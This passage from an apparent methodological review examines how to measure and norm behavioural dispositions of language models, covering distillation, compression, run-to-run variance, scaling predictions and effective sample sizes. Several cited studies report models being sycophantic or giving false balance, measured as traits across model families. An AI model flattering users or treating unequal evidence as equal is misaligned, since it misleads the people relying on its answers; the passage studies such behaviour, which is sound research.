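**Distillation.** A small model may also owe some of its behaviour to a larger one. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a more capable model. The model that Jeong lists as DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters was made this way. Jeong obtained it through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, under the label "deepseek-r1:8b", and Ollama's page for that label gives the architecture as Qwen3. According to LM Studio's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*, the model's developers trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters.

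Ollama's "deepseek-r1" label has not always referred to the same model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that DeepSeek's original 8-billion-parameter version, from January 2025, was based on Llama 3.1. Ollama added the May 2025 version, based on Qwen3, under the same label. Jeong's 2026 study probably used the Qwen3 version, but it does not give a download date. Either version shares its base with another model in the sample, so the nine tuned models are not fully independent. The Qwen3 version would also form an accidental matched pair with the Qwen3 model in Jeong's sample. The two have about the same number of parameters but Reactivity scores of 0.41 and 0.20, so something other than size would have to explain the difference.

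**Compression.** People who run models on their own computers often use compressed versions, in which each weight has fewer possible values. Developers typically release weights with 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Ollama's default downloads can be much smaller. The next table compares the file for deepseek-r1:8b with those on two other pages, Ollama's *llama3:8b* and *llama3:8b-text-q8_0*. The last column is the file size in bits divided by the number of parameters.

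| Download | Kind of model | Parameters (billions) | File size (gigabytes) | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3:8b | instruction-tuned, default download | 8.03 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| llama3:8b-text-q8_0 | base, 8-bit version | 8.03 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| deepseek-r1:8b | distilled reasoning model, default download | 8.19 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

None of the labels in Jeong's list specifies a level of compression, so the study presumably used each model's default, which can differ between models. The base and tuned Llama 3 files, for example, have the same number of parameters but store their weights at very different precision. Comparing such files would mix the effect of tuning with any effect of compression. The same problem arises when researchers compare compressed small models on their own computers with large models on a company's servers, which may run at higher precision.

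**Active parameters.** Some models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, use only part of their network for each token, so their size can be measured in total or active parameters. The choice can change the order of models within a family. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active. It is about seven times as large as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by total parameters, but smaller by active parameters. This does not affect Jeong's sample, because all ten models use their whole network for every token.

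### How much two training runs can differ

Even if researchers controlled all these differences, two models could still behave differently by chance. Training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order, so repeating it produces a different model. The ten runs at each size in van der Wal and colleagues' study show how large this effect is, because they used the same training data and settings and differed only in these random choices.

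Overall accuracy was similar across runs of the same size, with two exceptions among the models with 410 million parameters. Both had sudden jumps in training loss. The answers to individual questions varied much more. On multiple-choice tests, agreement between runs settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. If a test has four equally popular options, two models agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on

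0.25 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 62.5%

Two models can have the same size, training data and accuracy and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

Measures of gender bias also varied considerably between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues think this variation comes mostly from unreliable tests, which may be small or contain poor questions, rather than from real differences in bias. Researchers who measure temperament with a short set of prompts have the same problem. Without several training runs and a reliable test, they cannot tell whether two models differ because of size, randomness in training or noise in the measurement.

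Chance also affects somewhat larger models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) repeated training runs for models with one billion parameters. For some training datasets, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy on most tasks. At that level, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty.

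Both studies tested base models. Instruction tuning adds its own randomness, so the variation between runs in dispositions such as stance compliance could be larger or smaller in tuned models than in base models. Companies normally release only one run at each size, so outsiders cannot measure this variation directly.

### When small experiments predict large models

Developers rely on small experiments because large ones are expensive. Magnusson and colleagues tested how often the results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better model at one billion parameters. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion parameters and three random starting points for each combination of dataset and size.

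Ranking datasets by the performance of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for larger models in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did better than ranking at a single size with the same amount of computation. The trends for different datasets often crossed as the models grew, which a ranking at one size cannot predict.

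The success of predictions also depended heavily on the test. Very small experiments could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, predictions were little better than guessing until the researchers used models of the target size. Success sometimes depended on the choice of measure too. Small models solved too few programming problems for their accuracy to be informative, but the probability they gave to the right solution predicted which dataset was better about 80% of the time. A similar change might help in studies of behaviour, where researchers could measure how far an objection shifts the probability of an answer instead of recording only whether the answer changes.

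A small experiment can lead to the wrong conclusion because of one training setting. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a dataset. The original version gave better results at one common learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the result. Their remedy was to use a learning rate far below the usual one. The small model's ranking of 23 datasets then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned model with one billion parameters.

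Extrapolating from small models to larger ones adds further uncertainty. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried to recover a smooth relation between size and loss from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no relation when they tested only 4 combinations of settings at each size. The relation was clear with 64 combinations, and their estimate of it was accurate with 256. Even then, independent estimates that agreed closely near the data diverged at much larger sizes.

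They also compared two designs that place normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, at different points in the network. The design with these layers before each main operation did better over the sizes they tested, but the same small-model data supported opposite predictions about very large models, depending on how the researchers treated the minimum loss. When they estimated a separate minimum for each design, the other design was predicted to overtake eventually. When they assumed a shared minimum, the design that did better in the tests was predicted to stay ahead.

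Many abilities do not follow a smooth trend. Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. More flexible methods may improve predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict later accuracy from the earlier results of many public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

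Dispositions may be harder to predict than accuracy. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss, a measure of how well they predict text, have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, but they warn that this link breaks when the data changes. Companies also add instruction tuning, and they may use different examples for small and large models. A prediction based on the base model's loss would miss the effects of that choice.

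The few comparisons of dispositions across model sizes include some reversals. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found that 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters, as the researchers had expected. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was −0.475, so it tended to be less sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. This is a single model, and its training, rather than its size, may be the cause. Still, generalising from most of the smaller models would have given the wrong prediction for it.

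### A design that would test the claim

A better test would cover several model families with at least five well-separated sizes in each. Researchers would measure every model with the same prompts, settings and level of compression, and then fit the regression

y = a_f + b_f log₁₀ N + error

Here y is a model's score on one measure, f is its family, and N is its number of parameters. The baseline a_f is the family's predicted score when log₁₀ N = 0. The slope b_f is the change in score when size increases tenfold within that family. The error covers everything else, including random variation in training, measurement noise and any departure from a straight line. Researchers should fit separate regressions for the level of a trait and for its stability, because size could affect one without affecting the other.

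Each family needs its own slope because the effect of size can vary between families. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested sycophancy on medical questions. Sycophancy fell clearly with size among Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, but the trend was weaker among Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Seo and colleagues found that larger models in most families were better at correcting a mistake, but Mistral was an exception. A single slope would hide such differences. For example, if two families had slopes of +0.1 and −0.1, the average would be zero even though size matters in both.

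Five sizes allow a rough check for curvature, which two or three sizes cannot provide. The spread of sizes matters even more than their number. If σ is the standard deviation of the error, the standard error of the slope in one family is

σ / √[Σ(log₁₀ N − average of log₁₀ N)²]

Suppose stability runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.05. With models of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters, the standard error of the slope is 0.05/1.58 = 0.032. With models of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 billion, it is 0.05/0.53 = 0.094, about three times as large. Researchers who could test only small models would need about nine times as many model families for the same precision, even if the true slope were the same in every family.

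The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as negligible. A limit on the slope is more useful than a limit on the correlation, because a narrower range of sizes tends to shrink the correlation but only makes the slope less precise. They might treat an average change of less than 0.05 per tenfold increase in size as too small to matter. If the true slopes varied between families with a standard deviation of 0.03 and averaged zero, eight families with the wide range of sizes (40 models) would give roughly an 80% chance of showing that the average is negligible. The researchers should also report how much the slopes vary, since a negligible average would not rule out a substantial effect in some families.

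Few existing families meet these requirements. Llama 3.1 has three sizes, and the main Gemma 3 series has four. Even more complete families could not settle the causal claim, because researchers would have to train the models themselves to test it. Repeated runs take the least compute at small sizes. Lourie and colleagues' *Small-Scale Experiments* estimates that training a billion-parameter model once takes as much compute as 64 runs with a 134-million-parameter model, if training data grows in proportion to size. But models that small may not follow a conversation well enough to show whether they yield under pressure, so the causal test would probably need at least some models with billions of parameters.

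The same data could test Jeong's suggestion that a small model's profile might characterise its whole family. Researchers would fit the regression without the largest model in each family, predict that model's score, and compare the prediction with its actual score. They should also check whether this prediction is more accurate than a simpler one, the average score of large models from other families. If it is not, the small models' profiles would be of little use for screening the large model.

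## How norms for a population of models could be estimated

Whether a model with a Reactivity score of 0.35 is unusually reactive depends on how other models score. Researchers interpret an individual score by comparing it with a norm, which is the distribution of that score in a defined population. A model at the 90th percentile, for example, scores higher than 90% of the population.

Existing samples of language models are too small to give precise percentiles for behaviour. Their effective size is smaller still, because many of the models are related. Forty models from eight families may provide only as much information as twelve unrelated ones.

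### Norms borrowed from people or from the same few models

In game experiments before the index, Mistral reacted so strongly to changes in its instructions and settings that Jeong first interpreted the behaviour as a disorder. Jeong later called this interpretation premature, because a diagnosis requires knowing how much variation is normal. The index is meant to provide that knowledge, and Jeong presents its ten profiles as a "population-level" baseline.

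Jeong derived the provisional cutoffs from the same ten models being classified, so some models were bound to count as high and others as low. The labels also don't show how unusual a model is. Mistral is labelled Fluid because its Reactivity is 0.35, but three of the other eight tuned models are also Fluid, and all three score higher.

Many questionnaires already have human norms, but these describe the wrong population. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Some items are forward ("I worry about things") and others are reversed ("I keep my cool"). An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but a model that tends to agree with everything will agree with both. If F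 and R are the average answers to forward and reversed items on a scale from 1 to 5, then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

response bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to every item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, it would score 4 for neuroticism and look anxious by human norms.

People with high averages on forward neuroticism items tended to have low averages on reversed ones (a correlation of −0.82), but among models the correlation was +0.68. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, depending on the trait, compared with 9% to 16% among people. Five models gave the same answer to every item. A percentile from human norms would therefore mostly compare a model's response bias with people's traits.

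Fictional characters are no better as a reference population. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) compared the self-ratings of 22 models with crowd ratings of 2,000 characters. The closest matches for closed models included Data, the android from *Star Trek*. If most models resemble Data, that resemblance is normal for a model.

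### Choosing the population

Researchers need a sampling frame, a list of the population from which to draw models. The obvious candidate is Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there in February 2026. Many do not contain language models, and many others contain modified copies of the same few models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged an earlier set of 1.86 million repositories into family trees with base models at their roots. Hugging Face does not include closed models such as Claude and GPT.

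The population could be every released model, one model per developer, or all models weighted by how much people use them. The choice can change the average considerably. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) measured false balance, the tendency to treat unequal evidence as equal, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three Anthropic models scored 1.45, 1.41 and 1.40. Three Meta models scored 2.23 (the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), 1.44 and 1.34. The table gives the average for these six models under each definition, using invented shares of use for the weighted average.

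| Population | Average false balance |
|---|---|
| Every model counts equally | 1.55 |
| One model per developer (its middle scorer) | 1.43 |
| Weighted by use, with half of all use going to the small Llama and a tenth to each other model | 1.82 |

A model with a score of 1.6 would be above average in the first two populations and below average in the third.

The right choice depends on the purpose of the norm. Weighting models by use suits estimates of the behaviour people typically encounter, while including one model per developer suits comparisons of companies' approaches. Bosnjakovic kept the small Llama in Meta's average because companies use such models for cheap, routine work, even though leaving it out would have moved Meta from last to third of five developers on false balance.

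Weighting models by how much people use them is difficult. Download counts are public, but one download may serve millions of people or nobody, and closed models have no downloads. Downloads also include many modified models that behavioural studies rarely test. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) was the most common kind of modification, at 21% of downloads, followed by continued pretraining at 16% and compression at 4%.

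Researchers can test every model when the population is small and they can run all of its models, such as those a hospital is considering or those a company currently sells. Such a census removes sampling error, although each score still contains measurement error. Nobody could realistically test every repository on Hugging Face, and outsiders have no access to unreleased models or to closed ones that companies have withdrawn.

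### Fixing the test conditions

Jeong argues that a model with a new system prompt is a different agent and may have a different profile, but tested each model only with its default prompt. Default prompts can differ between models, so the models were not necessarily tested under the same conditions.

Prompts can have a large effect on consistency. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave models decision problems and measured how often they reversed a decision after seeing their own previous answer. In newer models, a prompt to separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding lowered the reversal rate from 0.385 to 0.069. A model tested with that prompt would look much steadier than average if it were compared with norms collected without it.

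A bare prompt, which gives a model no context, can itself skew the answers. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models did this with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In 77% of cases, a country's rank on a question differed significantly between at least two of these contexts. Without a context, all five models favoured countries of the Global North more than they did on average across the contexts. Norms estimated from bare prompts would misrepresent how these models answer when they have a task to do.

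Context affects some models more than others, so researchers could not correct for its effect by adding a constant to every score. The country rankings produced by Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, against 15 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It would be safer to publish separate norms for several realistic conditions, each with its exact prompt, temperature, level of compression and test date.

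### Whether a score means the same thing in different families

Norms that cover several families also require measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same trait in the same way in every group. In a simple model of a test item,

expected score = τ + λ × trait

Here λ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and τ is the score a model would get on it if its trait level were zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as survey respondents, explains two levels of invariance. Metric invariance requires each item to have the same λ in every group. Scalar invariance also requires the same τ. Without scalar invariance, comparing overall scores between groups can mislead.

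Suppose a test counts phrases such as "note that" as signs of friendliness, as part of Jeong's Sociality test does, and models in one of two families use such phrases out of habit. τ might then be 0.20 in that family and 0.10 in the other, with λ at 0.5 in both. If one model from each family had the same sociability, with a trait level of 0.2, the first would score 0.30 and the second 0.20. The first would get a higher percentile because of its style.

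Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, found a similar problem in tests of ability. They looked for questions that models from some families answered correctly more often than equally able models from others, then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark with the smallest family differences. Overall rankings changed little, but many models with close scores swapped places. On four of the five benchmarks, this happened to 31% to 47% of pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other, compared with typically 11% to 25% when the same number of questions was chosen at random. On the fifth benchmark, swaps were no more common than with random selection.

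This evidence concerns accuracy, but norms for behaviour could have the same weakness. Scores near the middle of a distribution are often close together, so if a test works slightly differently for one model family, a model from that family could move past many others in the ranking. Models with extreme scores would be less affected.

The structure of a questionnaire sometimes differs between models. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had models simulate survey answers about study habits, and a standard statistical test found four underlying factors in Gemini's answers, five in Claude's and Mistral's, six in GPT's and seven in Llama's. Contreras's scales were mostly stable when the analysis left out one developer's models at a time, but the verbosity scale changed substantially without OpenAI's four models.

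Researchers can drop the items that work differently from one family to another, or publish separate norms for each family. Either way, they need enough models per family to detect those items. Zheng and Yang had 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark, far more than any of the behavioural samples discussed here.

### How many unrelated models a sample is worth

Models from one family tend to have similar scores, so each additional relative adds less information. The usual correction, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is the design effect. For families of equal size,

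design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number = n / design effect

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family. This correlation is also the share of the variation between models that comes from differences between families. With 40 models in eight families of five and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the effective number is 40/3.4 = 11.8. The table compares this sample with others that have the same within-family correlation.

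| Sample | Number of models | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 families of 5 | 40 | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| 8 families of 50 | 400 | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| 20 families of 2 | 40 | 1.6 | 25.0 |
| 40 families of 1 | 40 | 1.0 | 40.0 |

Spreading the original 40 models over 20 families more than doubles the effective number of independent models, while testing ten times as many models from the same eight families adds less than two.

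Bosnjakovic's results allow a rough estimate of ρ, the within-family correlation. Depending on the trait, the spread of the developers' average scores was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical spread among one developer's models. With about three models per developer, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 for false balance and 0.8 for sycophancy on moral questions. The 40 models would then count as about 18 independent models for false balance and 10 for sycophancy. These estimates come from at most six developers, so ρ could easily be higher or lower. Researchers should estimate it separately for each trait.

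Sometimes a model's family reveals little about its score. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires and found one dimension that explained 47% of the variation in their scores. On this dimension, GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and the highest score was 8.05.

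**Identifying related models.** Related models cannot always be identified by their names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, or were similar in size. On a separate leaderboard, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information indicating that the two were directly related.

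Genealogical methods can help find such links. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts techniques for reconstructing the evolution of species, using the similarity of models' outputs to measure how closely they are related. It recovered the correct family tree for five Mistral models with a known history. Its trees need careful reading because the method places every model at the tip of a branch, even one that is the ancestor of others. *LLM DNA* (2025) used a similar approach and generally recovered known lineages, such as the path from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

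Family trees also show that some relatives are closer than others, which a simple correction for family ignores. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes this problem in the study of human languages, where such a correction treats Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and Greek. Applied to language models, it would ignore the difference between a compressed copy and a distant successor. It would also leave unclear which family a distilled model belongs to when its weights come from one family and its training examples from another.

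**Unequal families.** A more general formula, given in *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a study of price experiments, allows a different correlation for every pair of models:

effective number = 1ᵀR⁻¹1

R is the table of correlations between all pairs, R⁻¹ is its inverse, and 1 is a column of ones. The formula gives the effective number when researchers weight the models to make the average as precise as possible. Suppose one family has 33 models, seven others have one each, and the correlation is again 0.6. The best weighting gives an effective number of 8.6, but a plain average of the 40 scores is only as precise as an average over 2.4 unrelated models. For unequal groups, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average family size in the simpler formula. That shortcut would wrongly give 11.8 here.

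Such weights greatly reduce the influence of the large family. If its models behave differently from the rest, the weighted average no longer describes a population in which every model counts equally.

**Correlated votes.** Some published effective numbers are much lower, but they measure how many independent votes a group of models provides. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models shared so many mistakes that they were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6, with errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Mistakes that all families share are a serious problem when models vote on the right answer, but in a norm, a tendency that all models share is part of the average. These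 figures therefore do not show how many models a norm would need.

### Averages, spread and percentiles

With an effective number of 12, the 95% margin of error for the average is 1.96/√12 = 0.57 standard deviations. It would be 0.31 with 40 unrelated models. Even with 12 unrelated models and normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could also plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.7 times the observed one.

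Percentiles are less certain still. If a proportion p of the sample scores below a model, the margin of error for its percentile is approximately

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where n is the effective number. At the 10th percentile this is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/12) = 0.17, or 17 percentage points either way. Since no percentile can be below zero, a better method is the Wilson interval, which stays within the possible range. It runs from about the 2nd to the 37th percentile. A model that appears to be among the least reactive tenth could therefore be extremely unusual or not far below the middle.

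These figures are approximations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using an effective number in a formula for independent observations is only a first step, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. The margin of 17 points is probably somewhat too wide, because related models are less correlated in whether they fall in the lowest tenth than in their exact scores. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.6 between scores corresponds to about 0.32 for falling in the lowest tenth, which gives an effective number of about 17 for this percentile and a margin of 14 points.

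Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 138 unrelated models. With families of five and a design effect of 3.4, it would take about 470 models from 94 families. Researchers who want precise percentiles should therefore look for more families before testing more models from the same ones.

Researchers should also test each model several times so that they can estimate the measurement noise and remove it from the spread. Noise widens the distribution of scores. If it accounts for 30% of the variance, the observed standard deviation is 1/√0.7 ≈ 1.2 times the true one.

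### Norms by size and over time

A model can be unusual among all models but ordinary for its size. In Jeong's sample, SmolLM2 had the lowest formal compliance of the nine tuned models, at 0.681. A straight line fitted to the other eight models predicts 0.67 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so SmolLM2 scored about as expected for its size.

Someone choosing a model to follow strict formatting rules needs to compare it with models of all sizes, because an error does the same harm whatever the model's size. A comparison with models of similar size is more useful to a developer checking whether a small model's training went well. Most leading closed models cannot be compared by size because their developers keep their sizes secret.

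Norms by size are worth the complexity only if size predicts the score. Among Meyer and colleagues' 46 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the strength of response bias was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never significant. Even at −0.25, taking size into account would narrow the distribution of scores by only 3%. A regression with a separate slope for each family would show whether the same size norms could be used for all families.

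Norms also go out of date. Bosnjakovic compared older and newer models from four developers on up to eight kinds of undesirable behaviour, including several forms of sycophancy. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. This evidence is limited because the comparisons involve only four pairs of models, some of which may also differ in size. But if the trend is general, a new model with ordinary sycophancy for its generation would look unusually low in sycophancy against old norms.

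Each set of norms therefore needs a date and a list of its models. When researchers update the norms, they could retest some open-weight models whose weights have not changed. If those models' scores shift, the cause must be the test or the software. If their scores stay the same while the average score of newly released models changes, the population has probably changed.

### What existing samples cover

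The next table compares four samples. The last column shows the effective number for a plain average, assuming that models from the same family or developer have a correlation of 0.6. For Jeong, the distilled DeepSeek model and the model that shares its base count as the same family. Jeong reports six developers, but the nine tuned models come from eight: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Hugging Face, LG, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

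| Study | Models | Developers | Sizes | Conditions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong (tuned models) | 9 | 8 (6 by Jeong's count) | 1.7 to 9 billion | Temperature 0, default prompts | 7 |
| Contreras | 25 | 17 | Mixed, many undisclosed | Temperature 1, 30 runs per item, minimal prompt | 15 |
| Bosnjakovic | 18 | 6 | 8 billion to undisclosed | Temperature 0, one run per item | 8 |
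| Lee and Park | 26 | 4 | Mostly undisclosed | Repeated Korean-language decisions, two main prompts | 6 |

Lee and Park tested almost three times as many models as Jeong, but their models came from only four companies, so their sample may provide no more information about models in general.

Contreras covers the widest range of developers. The study weights repeated runs so that each model counts once, but it treats the 25 models as unrelated. It also scores each model relative to the average of the 25, so the scores show a model's place in that group, not in a wider population. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error at the 10th percentile would be about 15 points. The scores are also self-reports, which had little relation to how people rated the models' behaviour.

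Meyer et al. and Plisiecki et al. used samples about twice as large, but both relied mainly on questionnaires designed for people. Zheng and Yang's data come closest to the necessary scale. After choosing one model per family from each Hugging Face account, they still had 204 to 673 models per benchmark. A similar collection of behavioural scores would be large enough for useful norms if it covered enough families. Zheng and Yang's data cover only five, so even hundreds of accounts may represent few independent lines of development.

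### Designed products and finite populations

It may seem wrong to treat language models as draws from a population, like people in a survey, because companies design them, copy one another's methods and decide which versions to release. Bosnjakovic accepts this and describes the 18 models as the companies' product lines, not as a random sample. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise limits some of its conclusions to the six models it tested.

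But a norm can describe a finite set without any assumption about how its members came to exist. Engineers choose the weight of every car, yet we can still calculate what share of the cars on sale weigh more than two tonnes. Similarly, if researchers test all 25 models on a list, they can calculate each model's percentile within that list, with measurement error as the only source of uncertainty. Relatedness between the models then does not affect the precision of the average, because there are no untested models to generalise to.

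If researchers test only some of the models, they can choose them from the list at random. The margin of error shrinks as the sample covers more of the list. For a simple random sample of n from N unrelated models, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), so testing 20 out of 25 reduces it to 45% of its usual size.

Climate scientists face a similar problem with their models, which are also designed products. *ClimateSet* (2023) explains that models from different institutes can share components, and that one model may contribute 97 simulations to a collection while another contributes one. For this reason, some of the weighting methods described in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) reduce the influence of closely related models.

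The objection is stronger when researchers generalise to models that do not exist yet. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares how models score the same texts, treats its seven providers as draws from a wider population of possible models. This assumption helps to estimate how much results might change with another provider, but the seven could not have been drawn at random because no list of that population exists. If next year's models share a new training method that none of this year's used, even a complete census of current models would be a poor guide to them.
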